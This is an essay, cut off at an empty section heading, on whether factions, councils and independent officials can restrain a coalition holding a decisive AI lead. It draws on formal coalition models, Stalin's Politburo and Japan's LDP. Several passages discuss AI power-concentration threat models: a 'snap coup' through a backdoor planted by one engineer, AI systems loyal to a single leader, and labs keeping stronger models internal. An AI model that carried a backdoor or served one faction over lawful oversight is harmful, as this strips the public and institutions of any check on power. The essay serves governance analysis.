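# Whether Internal Pluralism Can Check Power Inside a Single Dominant AI Coalition

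## The question, and what counts as a check from inside

Much of the restraint on a powerful organisation comes from its rivals. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to a competitor, and a government that threatens its neighbours has to consider how their armies might respond. If one AI company or state gained a decisive lead in AI, meaning an advantage large enough to override all rivals, any remaining restraint would have to come from people who share in its power, such as directors, senior officials and engineers. Political history offers a good deal of evidence on whether such insiders can restrain a leader, because some parties have governed for decades without a serious opponent. It is less clear how far that evidence applies to AI.

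Experts disagree about whether any actor can gain a decisive lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three views. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligent AI will be able to dominate everyone else militarily and economically. The extinction doctrine expects people to lose control of the AI itself, in which case it would hardly matter who oversaw its developer. The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone such dominance. Internal checks matter most if the dominance doctrine is right, and Amadori and colleagues warn that a state could win the race and then become unstable. Whoever controlled the AI could overturn every existing political or military authority in a "snap coup", perhaps through a backdoor installed by a single engineer.

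### Why a decisive lead seems possible

Nobody held a decisive lead in AI in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, framed the problem as one for a world where "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. The worry is that a small lead could grow.

The usual mechanism is AI that does AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best system also improves fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a toy model of how a head start behaves under growth of this kind. They apply it to economies, but the arithmetic is general. Let size at time $t$ be $e^{t^n}$, and let the leader be a fixed time $c$ further along the same curve. The leader is then larger by a factor of

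$$R(t) = e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}.$$

With $n = 1$, which is ordinary exponential growth, the factor stays at $e^c$. With $n = 2$ and $c = 1$, it is about 20 at $t = 1$ and about 150 at $t = 2$. The follower falls further behind even though the leader's head start in time stays the same. The size of the leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether growth keeps speeding up.

The best evidence on that comes from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speedup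 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these count equally, labour has to rise by the square of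 that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, the present requirement is higher, at around ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Whether the loop can run away is still disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI in a closed loop) less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any gain from extra labour,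 though the shortage could still limit gains later. In the toy model, this means nobody yet knows whether $n$ will stay above 1.

A second reason to expect a wide gap is that companies use their best models before anyone else can. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the unreleased models at both companies are far more powerful than the public ones. It also reports that people at both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use only. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product, who said that early access to the model Astra had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. An executive's praise for the company's own model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's usage figures, which show that by mid-August its research staff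 were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every human workday.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen for commercial reasons. Releasing a model takes safety filters, cloud partners, lawyers and extra training, which distract from building the next one. Reaching superintelligence first is also worth far more than the revenue from a little more use of the current model. And as progress speeds up, a three-month delay in release means a bigger difference in capability.

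A government could also create a decisive lead by bringing its companies together. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario in which the US government fears a Chinese advance and places all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models forecast disaster and the attempt fails. The council formally has several centres of power, but they all take advice from the same source.

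In 2026 people in the United States were debating whether to centralise control of AI, but there was no settled plan for doing so. Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* for taking the technology out of the hands of a few rich owners. That June, Adam Thierer argued against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, likening the demand for it to the calls for political control that have followed earlier communications technologies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile account, says President Trump's supporters were already giving the federal government ownership stakes in private companies.

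A decisive lead is still not certain. 80,000 Hours also notes that the feedback loop could peter out and let laggards catch up, or that a shift away from expensive training could give many actors equally good AI. In either case, outside rivals would continue to check the leader's power. Legislatures are a slower safeguard. Amodei (2026) observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the big AI companies' code in only four years.

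### Coalitions, factions and officials

Even an organisation with a decisive lead contains more than one person with power. Its dominant coalition is the group of people and organisations that jointly controls a state, party or company that no outside rival can currently displace. Insiders are members of the coalition, and outsiders are everyone else who lives under its power. If a company were far enough ahead in AI, nearly everyone on Earth would be an outsider.

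A coalition has internal pluralism if it contains several centres of power that can oppose one another. Twelve directors who all owe their seats to the chief executive form a single centre of power, so a board of three directors with separate backers may be more pluralistic.

Internal pluralism can restrain a leader by several routes, and the historical record is richest on these:

- Factional rivalry. A faction is an organised group inside a party or company with its own leader, members and resources. Faction leaders usually want the top job, so they have a motive to watch whoever holds it and a following to use against them. They may also prefer to split the spoils and keep quiet.
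- Leadership rotation, the regular replacement of the top leader under a rule or firm convention. Rotation limits how long one person can gather power, and it warns allies not to stake everything on the current leader. It puts no limit on what a leader does before the term runs out.
- Bureaucratic independence, the ability of officials to refuse, investigate or delay when the leader cannot remove them at will. An official who can refuse once and is out of a job the next morning does not have it.

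Power-sharing means that a coalition's leader gives allies a lasting share of decisions or benefits. It tends to hold only as long as the allies can punish a leader who goes back on it. Their ability to do that depends largely on their exit options, meaning what they could gain by leaving, such as by joining a rival party or another employer. An engineer with five job offers, for example, risks less by objecting than one with none. Personal rule results when the allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove the leader.

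Allies can also endanger one another. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup both wants to expel the rest and can do so, a condition that formal models of political bargaining make precise. AI systems could also have singular loyalty, meaning that they obey one person or small group over laws and institutions. A leader with enough such systems might need few human allies.

### Four meanings of "checking power"

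People who say that a party or a board "checked" its leader may mean that it removed the leader, blocked a decision, or protected outsiders from abuse, or that the people in charge gave up power after losing a vote or an election. A coalition can do any one of these and fail at the others.

Northgate, an invented example, is a company with a decisive lead in AI. Its board has four researchers and three investors. It takes four votes to dismiss the chief executive, Marsh, and five to approve a large contract. Marsh wants to sell a government a system that reads the private messages of people who have never dealt with Northgate.

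Suppose the four researchers dismiss Marsh for breaking a promise about their computing budget. They install a colleague who likes the contract just as much, and the board approves the contract unanimously. The board has removed a leader, which many boards never do, but the people whose messages Northgate reads are no better off.

Now suppose Marsh survives, but the three investors vote no because they think the price is too low. The contract gets four votes and fails. This is a real block on a decision Marsh wanted, but it lasts only until the customer doubles its offer. A veto protects outsiders only when the people who hold it have some reason to care about them, and the investors objected only to the price.

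An inspector could protect outsiders instead. The inspector would serve a fixed term at Northgate, could not be dismissed by Marsh or the board, and could order the company to delete messages it had no right to read. Marsh would keep the job and the contract would stand, but outsiders would be better off than under either boardroom revolt, at least if the inspector is competent and the deletion order is carried out.

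Finally, suppose the shareholders vote out Marsh and all seven directors. The model runs on access keys held by Marsh and two engineers. Northgate's leaders have given up power after losing only if those three hand the keys to the new board. Otherwise, the vote has replaced the directors without giving the new ones control of the model. No one could have predicted which would happen from the earlier episodes, because a board that is quick to sack its chief executive may still refuse to leave.

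The restraints do not match these meanings one to one. Factional rivalry should help most with removing leaders and blocking decisions. Rotation removes leaders on a timetable and gives a coalition practice in handing over power, though normally to another insider. Independent officials seem most likely to help outsiders. Giving up power after losing is the hardest outcome for any of these restraints to secure, because the whole coalition must accept a loss.

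### Why compare AI coalitions with dominant parties

No company or state has held a decisive lead in AI, so any evidence has to come from similar cases. Ordinary monopolies, such as railways or telephone companies, are a poor match because they still answer to courts and to a government that can break them up. A party that controls the government is a closer match because it faces much weaker outside checks.

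In a dominant-party system, one party keeps winning office for decades although other parties may compete. A. A. Ostroverkhov lists more than 130 such systems between 1950 and 2017. Some were democratic, and the standard example is India under the Congress party before the Emergency of the 1970s. Others held elections that the opposition had no realistic chance of winning. A one-party state bans other parties, or permits them only if they do not compete for power. Angola was a one-party state under the MPLA from 1975 to 1992 and has since been a dominant-party system, in which the MPLA has stayed in office against legal opponents. Among the most instructive cases, the ruling parties of Japan, Mexico and Singapore ran dominant-party systems, while China is a one-party state.

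These parties resemble an imagined AI coalition in their long rule, weak outside rivals and real internal politics. Because no opponent could take office, the contest for power moved inside the party, among people who had to keep working together afterwards. But the comparison can give insiders too much credit. Raymond Suttner, a former leader of South Africa's African National Congress, objected that the idea of a dominant-party system focuses too much on elections and neglects popular politics organised in other ways. A ruling party may have backed down because of strikes or protests, with its factions merely following.

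The parties also differed from an AI coalition in two ways that made restraint easier. Except in China, they faced elections, and even an election they expected to win gave them some reason to notice the public. All of them also needed millions of people to carry out orders. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, even a dictator relies on supporters who can desert, a dependence that obedient AI could remove. It is therefore a bad sign for AI if insiders failed to hold a leader back even with these advantages. Any success they had may have depended partly on the voters and the millions of subordinates.

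Another difference is speed. Party factions could take years to organise against a leader. In METR's measurements up to early 2025, which Amadori and colleagues cite, the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a single six-year presidential term like those Mexico used would span about ten doublings. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe progress as rapid and increasingly hard to measure.

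## When allies can restrain a leader: the formal models

People who could seize power together have reason to fear one another. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives this as one reason a human group with a decisive lead might not use it. If a hundred people were in a position to take over, sixty of them could do it and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone in the original hundred can foresee this, and so may prefer to uphold the existing norms.

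If it worked, this restraint would be valuable to outsiders too, because the hundred would leave everyone else alone out of fear of each other. Bostrom notes that an AI that was a single agent would not have this problem. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) adds that even extremely capable AI might not act as one unit, since different parties could control different copies. Those parties would have the same reasons for caution as Bostrom's hundred.

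Bostrom does not work out how far the unravelling would go, but if it stops at some point, the people who expect to remain have no reason to hold back.

### Which coalitions hold together

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin calculated when a coalition stops expelling its members. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power. A group within the coalition is *winning* if it holds more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the coalition's total power, where $\alpha$ is one half under simple majority rule. A winning group can expel everyone else, who then lose their power permanently. Nobody can make a binding promise, so before joining a plot each member must consider who would be expelled next.

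Their exact condition for a *self-enforcing* coalition is that no smaller group inside it is both winning and itself self-enforcing. The condition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because one person alone is always self-enforcing and larger coalitions can be checked in order of size. If several groups qualify, the one with the least total power takes over, since its members then get the largest shares of the spoils. Under simple majority rule, this gives some odd results:

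- Two members with different amounts of power are unstable. The stronger has more than half and expels the weaker.
- Powers of 3, 4 and 5 are stable. Any two members could outvote the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with someone stronger, and so refuses.
- With 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker members expel the strongest. Together they have 12 of the 22 units, and they know that they can live with each other afterwards.
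- With 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, all five are safe. The member with 20 has just under half of the 42 units. The other four have 22 and could expel that member, but the one with 10 would be next, and so won't join.

The five-member coalition is stable only while it stays complete. If any of the four weaker members dies or resigns, the other three have at most 19 units between them, and the member with 20 rules alone. A strong member is not necessarily safe either. In the four-member example, the member with 10 units loses everything, but would have ruled alone with 13. A leader with close to half of the total power therefore has a strong motive to pass the halfway mark quickly.

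When members are nearly equal in power, only coalitions of certain sizes are self-enforcing. Under majority rule these sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous one plus one. A coalition of four, five or six is unstable because some three members can expel the rest and remain stable themselves. In a coalition of seven, three members are no longer a majority, and any group of four, five or six that expelled the rest would then break up, so all seven are safe.

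The next stable sizes are 31 and 63, so the model gives an answer for Bostrom's hundred people if they are nearly equal in power. Fear of a later purge would deter sixty of them from plotting, because thirty-one could expel the other twenty-nine and be stable. But sixty-three could shut out the other thirty-seven without fearing a further purge. Real conspirators probably couldn't count this precisely. If they can't, their uncertainty may restrain them better than the model's logic would.

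A natural response is to require a larger majority for expulsions. This can backfire. Take the members with 3, 4 and 5 again, and suppose that expelling anyone now takes more than two thirds of the power. The members with 4 and 5 together have 9 of the 12 units, which is enough to expel the third. Afterwards neither can expel the other, because 5 out of 9 is less than two thirds. The rule has made the pair safe for both of its members, and therefore dangerous to the person outside it. With a four-fifths rule, all three are safe again. In general, if $k$ nearly equal members are self-enforcing, the next size that works is

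$$k' = \lfloor k/\alpha \rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A two-thirds rule gives 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, so it protects a group of four but not a group of three.

### How many allies must defect

In these examples, any member may turn on any other. Most real coalitions have a leader, and the allies must judge whether enough of them would desert together. Boix and Svolik derive a formula for when they would in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (draft 2009, published 2013).

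A ruler holds a share $\lambda$ of all political power, and a large number of local notables hold the rest. Governing takes a coalition with a share of at least $\kappa$. The ruler recruits just enough notables to get there, so the allies hold $\kappa - \lambda$ between them, and the notables left out hold $1 - \kappa$. Now suppose that a challenger wants to replace the ruler. Even with the support of everyone who was left out, the challenger is short by $\kappa - (1 - \kappa) = 2\kappa - 1$, and has to win that much power from the ruler's allies. As a fraction of the allies, this is

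$$\rho^* = \frac{2\kappa - 1}{\kappa - \lambda}.$$

If governing takes 60% of all power, the results are as follows.

| Ruler's own share ($\lambda$) | Share needed from allies | Fraction of allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | No rebellion can succeed |
| Above 0.6 | None | No rebellion can succeed |

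The challenger needs the same 0.2 from the allies in every row through 0.4, but has to find it in a shrinking pool. The required fraction therefore rises faster and faster, by 10 percentage points from 0.1 to 0.2 and by 33 from 0.3 to 0.4. Boix and Svolik restrict the model to $\lambda < 1 - \kappa$, which here means below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the ruler still needs some allies, but they cannot put anyone else in charge. They can at most cause a deadlock by leaving. Above 0.6, their leaving cannot cause a deadlock either.

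Enough discontented allies may exist without any of them daring to move first. Plots are secret, so in the model each ally hears a slightly different account of what the challenger is offering. Let $b$ be what an ally gets from the ruler and $r$ the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails. Boix and Svolik show that there is then only one equilibrium, in which an ally rebels if the offer looks better than

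$$s^* = \rho^*(r + b).$$

If $b$ and $r$ are both 1, the offer must exceed 0.8 when the ruler's share is 0.1, and about 1.33 when it is 0.3. So a rebellion against a stronger ruler needs more people and must offer each of them more. The ruler can raise the required offer further by rewarding allies more or punishing rebels more harshly, which are interchangeable for this purpose.

### What a council adds

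Allies also often can't tell whether the ruler is cheating them. Suppose the ruler has something to share in good years and nothing in crisis years, and only the ruler knows which kind of year it is. If the allies accept every claim of a crisis, the ruler will keep announcing crises. To prevent this, the allies have to consider any challenger's offer whenever they go unpaid, even when the crisis is real, so an honest ruler may fall because of a bad harvest.

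A council that reviews the accounts removes this problem. Boix and Svolik assume for simplicity that the council shows the allies exactly how much there is to share, so they need to threaten rebellion only when the ruler really cheats. Keeping the bargain is then also worth more to the ruler, who no longer risks being overthrown whenever a real crisis leaves less to share.

The size of the benefit depends on how much the ruler cares about the future. Let $\delta$ be the value that the ruler puts on next year's benefits relative to this year's. Let $\pi$ be the chance of a good year, $a$ the allies' total cut of a good year's benefits, and $\varphi$ the chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds. The ruler keeps the bargain if

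$$\delta \ge \frac{a}{a + \varphi(\pi - a)} \quad \text{without a council,} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{a}{a + \pi\varphi(1 - a)} \quad \text{with one.}$$

If 60% of years are good, the allies' cut is 0.4, and a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, the ruler shares only if $\delta$ is at least 0.80 without a council or 0.69 with one. A ruler with a $\delta$ of 0.75 would therefore cheat without a council and share with one. But if the chance of a successful rebellion falls to 10%, the thresholds rise to 0.95 and 0.92, and the same ruler cheats either way. If the chance falls to zero, both thresholds reach 1, and no ruler who prefers benefits now to benefits later will share. The council's members can still read the accounts, but they have no way to act on what they learn.

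Boix and Svolik note that a higher $\lambda$, the ruler's share of power, has two opposing effects. It makes the threat of rebellion less credible, but it also leaves the ruler with fewer allies to pay, and a smaller wage bill is less tempting to default on. The total effect is therefore ambiguous, and their prediction that power-sharing collapses as the ruler gets stronger relies on the loss of credibility being the larger effect. The ambiguity ends once no rebellion can succeed, because the ruler then has nothing to lose by cheating even a very small circle of allies.

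Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who wants to win power needs a council that can depose him. He must persuade captains to fight for him by promising them an income after victory. But once he has beaten his rivals, he can govern in peace without most of the captains and is tempted to stop paying them. The captains can foresee this, so they won't fight for him unless something will hold him to his promise.

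What the leader can promise depends on what the captains can do about a betrayal:

- An *absolute* leader deals with each captain separately. A cheated captain leaves, but the others don't find out.
- A leader with a *weak court* brings the captains together regularly, so that they all learn when one of them has been cheated. Even a courtier's unexplained absence is a clue. They then refuse to fight for the leader when the next challenger appears, but until that day the leader keeps all the revenue.
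- With a *strong court*, the captains' loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once, and the leader falls.

Myerson gives a numerical example. Power yields 90 units of revenue a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5 units. In equilibrium every contender has thirty captains, each of whom needs an income of 2.5 to make fighting worthwhile, so the leader gives away 75 of the 90 units. If a leader with a weak court faces rivals of this size, paying nobody and keeping the full revenue until the next challenge is worth 360 units, while paying the captains as promised is worth at most 109. No captain would believe this leader's promises, so the leader can't recruit any. A strong court solves the problem because a leader who cheated would lose everything.

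The weak court works only through outside challengers, and Myerson shows that it can sustain very little support when challenges are rare. If a coalition's lead is so decisive that it has no outside rivals, its council has to be able to remove the leader by itself. The leader also has the strongest reason to accept such a council before the victory, when supporters can still choose another side. For example, a company's founder has good reason to give early researchers real power over the leadership when they could all work elsewhere, but gains little by offering the same terms ten years later, when they have no rival left to join.

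Myerson disagrees with Boix and Svolik about where a council's power comes from. Myerson thinks it comes from shared expectations, with courtiers abandoning a disgraced leader because they expect each other to do so. Boix and Svolik accept that this is possible but doubt that such expectations decide much when the stakes are so high. They think allies look at harder facts, such as who holds how much power and what the challenger is offering. A clear and widely understood rule can itself give allies the power to remove a leader if Myerson is right, but can only help them use power they already have if Boix and Svolik are.

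### Stalin's Politburo

Boix and Svolik test their argument on the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's main decision-making body. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, its members generally followed formal rules about membership, agenda and decisions, and the leading figures settled important matters there. By the time of the purges, Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The formal rules stayed almost the same, but the real decisions moved to a smaller group of Stalin and four to eight others, depending on who was in favour. Stalin chose the members without an election and decided what they discussed, where and when. They often met late at night and kept no records.

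The formula takes the ruler's share of power as given, so it can't explain how Stalin got so far while his allies still had the means to stop him. Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) offers a mechanism. A dictator keeps trying to take a little more power at the allies' expense, and the allies see only ambiguous signs of it. Since a coup is dangerous and may fail, it makes no sense to attempt one over every suspicious appointment. Sometimes the allies do remove the dictator. If they don't, the dictator keeps the gain and the next coup is harder, so allies who wait for clear proof of the leader's intentions may get it only after they have lost the ability to remove the dictator. Svolik calls an autocracy contested while the allies can still credibly threaten removal. Once enough of these power grabs have succeeded to end that threat, the autocracy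 is established, which amounts to personal rule.

The purges alone are weak evidence for the models. Nobody measured Stalin's share of power, and historians infer it partly from the way he ignored his colleagues, which is what his share of power is supposed to explain. Two later episodes are more useful because something other than the Politburo's own politics changed the balance of power. During the Second World War, Stalin's associates regained some control over their own parts of the bureaucracy because of the demands of running the war. As soon as the war ended, he attacked several of them personally. Between 1950 and 1952, Stalin's health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. The others kept meeting without him, about forty times a year, and set up committees with clear rules on membership and procedure. After Stalin died in 1953, those rules became the basis of a revived collective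 leadership.

This fits Boix and Svolik's account better than Myerson's. The same written rules bound the leader in the 1920s but not in the 1940s, and the members began rebuilding working procedures as soon as Stalin's control weakened. But it doesn't refute Myerson. A dictator's share of power comes largely from people who obey because they expect everyone else to, so the distribution of power that Boix and Svolik appeal to also depends partly on expectations.

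The revived Politburo could threaten a leader again. In 1957, several members suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to eliminate them politically, and they tried to unseat him. They failed, but his colleagues removed him in 1964. Such checks within the leadership did not necessarily help people outside it. Boix and Svolik date the end of collective leadership to the purges, so it was still in place during the famine of 1932–33, in which millions died after the state took their grain.

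### What the models leave out

The models treat each person's power as fixed or as something only the leader can change, but real leaders also choose their allies. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin (2026) report that rulers commonly hire loyalists for jobs that require competence, and attribute this to the ruler's wish to survive. A leader who appoints people with no following of their own gains safety without taking power from anyone. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also assume that an expelled member loses everything, which ignores any options the member has elsewhere. An AI company's staff would have fewer options elsewhere if the company gained a decisive lead, and the assumption would then be closer to the truth.

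Ideology hardly appears either. Boix and Svolik allow that allies may value their benefits for ideological reasons, but they still treat those benefits as a quantity that the ruler divides up. Such a model leaves out the director who resigns on principle and the official who refuses an unlawful order, expecting to lose the job for it. If people like this are common, the models understate how much restraint is possible. But conviction can also help the leader, since allies who believe in the cause may put up with treatment that would make self-interested allies leave.

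These models also leave out the welfare of people outside the coalition, which is a more serious limit for those people. Myerson's court judges how the leader treats the courtiers, and its members may not even want more courtiers. In his example, partners who share the revenue equally would stop at twenty-two members against rivals of thirty, while a single leader would recruit thirty. Boix and Svolik's ruler recruits allies to exclude the rest of the population from government, and a central claim of their paper is that councils and parties help dictatorships last longer. For the same reason, an AI company's board that could reliably hold its chief executive to a bargain might keep the whole group in control of everyone else for longer than a quarrelling board would.

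## Japan: rival factions inside the Liberal Democratic Party

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has an unusually long record of insiders bringing down their own leaders. It formed in 1955 when two conservative parties with eight factions between them merged, and it has governed ever since apart from 1993–94 and 2009–12. The head of the majority party normally becomes prime minister, so for most of this period LDP politicians chose the prime minister from among themselves.

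The LDP's factions operated openly. Park (2001), in *Factional Dynamics in Japan's LDP Since Political Reform*, describes groups with their own offices, secretariats, weekly meetings and declared members. In April 2001 the largest faction had 102 of the party's 346 members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and the two largest together had 162, less than half. An LDP president therefore had to govern with the support of several factions, known as the mainstream, while the others waited for a chance to install someone else.

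### What faction leaders offered

A faction's members voted for party president as their leader asked. In return they got money, help with nominations and elections, and a turn in office.

Yoshimi Watanabe, whose father had led a faction, told Park that the faction spent more than ¥50 million on a newcomer who had no funds. Factions also paid their members at least twice a year.

Factions received cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their size and handed them out by seniority. Wada traces the seniority rule to Prime Minister Eisaku Sato in the late 1960s. The rule gave anyone who had won more than six or seven lower-house elections at least one chance at a cabinet post. The party also avoided giving any faction more than one of the four main party posts. Park thinks this sharing discouraged groups from leaving the party, and calls it a system of checks and balances.

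Larger factions won more posts, but politicians told Park that a faction that grew too large would split or drive the others to combine against it, much as the weaker members do in the coalition models. One man who had worked for a faction for 30 years said the best size was 60 to 70 members. Many thought the minimum was 30, because a candidate for party president needed recommendations from 30 colleagues.

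### Why politicians needed a faction

*The LDP at 50* (Köllner 2005) explains the unusual system Japan used to elect its lower house until 1993. Each district elected about four members, but each voter had one vote, for a named candidate. A popular candidate couldn't pass spare votes to a colleague. With 511 seats in 129 districts, a party needed an average of about two seats per district for a majority, so LDP candidates had to run against one another.

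Suppose the LDP has 48% of the vote in a four-seat district, and three opposition candidates have about 17% each. Two LDP candidates with 24% each will both win. If one of them is popular enough locally to take 40%, the other gets 8% and loses. If the party runs three candidates with 16% each, all three opposition candidates finish ahead of them, and the LDP wins only one seat.

A candidate in this position gained little by praising the party, because a rival in the same district belonged to it too. Having their own money and organisation mattered more, and a faction could help with both. By convention, if a district already had an LDP member from one faction, the next candidate had to seek endorsement through another. The rivalry between faction leaders in Tokyo was therefore also a rivalry between LDP politicians in the same district, and the party president couldn't end it by decree.

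Cox and Rosenbluth (1993), in *The Electoral Fortunes of Legislative Factions in Japan*, compared the election results of the five main factions. From 1960 to 1979 the results differed substantially, and the mainstream factions consistently did better than the rest. In the 1980s the differences were too small to detect statistically. Cox and Rosenbluth attribute the change to a shift in fund-raising from faction leaders to individual members, which made funds per member more equal across factions. If they are right, opposing the prime minister came to hurt a faction less in elections. Their explanation is plausible, but other things changed around 1980 too.

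The Diet replaced the old electoral system in 1994, which allows a better test of whether that system had kept factions alive. The new system had 300 single-member districts and 200 seats that parties filled from regional lists. The same reforms restricted donations to individual politicians and gave parties a public subsidy of ¥250 per citizen. In *Electoral Reform and the Fate of Factions*, Cox, Rosenbluth and Thies (1999) looked for changes after the first election under the new rules, in October 1996. Faction leaders' influence had fallen most over nominations and least over posts. Their followers had also become less willing to vote as told in party leadership contests. The sharpest decline came where the rules had changed most directly, which is good evidence for the electoral explanation, although it comes from the period around a single election.

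The factions survived the end of the system that had supported them. In December 1994 the party's president, Yohei Kono, declared that they should dissolve, but none of the major ones did. By 1999 they were raising less than a tenth of what they once had, according to one faction's administrator. One member told Park that the ¥2 million he received twice a year covered about a month of telephone or postage bills. But members still got posts through their factions. Fumio Kishida, then a second-term member, told Park that a politician had to belong to one to get the post he wanted. Kishida dissolved his own faction twenty-five years later, when he was prime minister.

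The factions' remaining power depended largely on the leader's willingness to keep sharing posts with them, and Junichiro Koizumi was unwilling to do so. He won the party presidency in 2001 against the head of the largest faction, thanks to the votes of ordinary party members, and picked his cabinet without asking the factions for names. In 2005, LDP rebels helped defeat his plan to privatise the post office. Koizumi dissolved the lower house, denied the rebels the party's endorsement and ran new candidates against them. The LDP won 296 of 480 seats. Rebels in single-seat districts had to beat the official candidate to win, whereas both could have been elected in a district with four seats.

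### Five removals

Nobusuke Kishi wanted the Diet to approve a revised security treaty with the United States. In May 1960 police dragged out Socialist members who were blocking the speaker, and Kishi held the vote around midnight with only his own party present. Several of his party rivals, including Takeo Miki and Ichiro Kono, stayed away. Enormous demonstrations followed, and a student died in one of them. Kishi announced his resignation in June, after the treaty had taken effect.

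Kishi's rivals in the party removed him but did not block his main decision, and they might not have been able to remove him without the street protests. Outsiders did gain something, because the next prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, avoided such confrontations and concentrated on economic growth.

Kakuei Tanaka led the party's most powerful faction. Two rivals, Miki and Takeo Fukuda, quit his cabinet in the summer of 1974. That October a monthly magazine published a long investigation into how Tanaka had become rich, and he announced his resignation the following month. Etsusaburo Shiina, an elder statesman, picked Miki as the successor to avoid a contest that might split the party. Miki led a small faction and had a reputation for honesty.

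This episode best supports the case that factional rivalry can check power. Journalists exposed the wrongdoing, but the party had a credible replacement ready, and his clean record had suddenly become valuable.

**Miki, 1976.** In February 1976 a US Senate subcommittee heard that the aircraft maker Lockheed had paid bribes in Japan. Miki asked Washington for its evidence and let prosecutors pursue the case, and they arrested Tanaka in July. By August most LDP members of the Diet had joined a campaign to remove Miki, which Shiina helped lead. Miki held out until the December election, in which the party lost its majority, and then resigned.

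The rival factions worked against the inquiry, or at least against the prime minister who had refused to stop it. They complained of his poor leadership, and some probably meant it. Tanaka kept his power after his arrest. He formally left the party, and in 1983 a court convicted him of taking ¥500 million in bribes, yet his faction grew to more than 110 members across the two houses. The next prime minister, Fukuda, was his bitter rival, but the three after Fukuda all needed Tanaka's support to get the job. Because the factions competed for votes, Tanaka was the most useful ally in the party even while he was a defendant in a bribery case.

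In May 1980, the Socialists proposed a vote of no confidence in Prime Minister Masayoshi Ohira, expecting to lose. But 69 LDP members, mostly from the factions of Fukuda and Miki, stayed out of the chamber, and the motion passed by 243 votes to 187. Ohira called an election and died during the campaign. The LDP won comfortably, and Zenko Suzuki, a member of Ohira's faction, succeeded him with Tanaka's backing.

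The absentees had complained about corruption, among other things. They showed that a minority of the ruling party could bring down a government, but the party's most powerful patron kept his position.

**Miyazawa, 1993.** After several more scandals, Kiichi Miyazawa promised electoral reform but failed to deliver it. In June 1993, 39 LDP members helped pass a motion of no confidence. A faction led by Tsutomu Hata and Ichiro Ozawa then left the party, as did a group of younger members. In *Overview*, Otake (1998) counts the younger group among the driving forces behind electoral reform. The LDP lost its majority in the July election, and an eight-party coalition took office.

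Tay gives a less idealistic account of the larger group. Its members had little hope of power inside the LDP, while a new party's success and the prospect of new electoral rules had improved their chances outside it. Ozawa had also risen as a protégé of Tanaka, so he was an unlikely champion of clean politics. Still, the 1993 removal did more for outsiders than the other four. The LDP handed over power after losing, and the new government passed the limits on donations. Selfish motives were enough to bring this about because the rebels could leave and take their voters with them. The LDP returned to office in less than a year by making the Socialist leader prime minister.

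### Whether officials governed or obeyed

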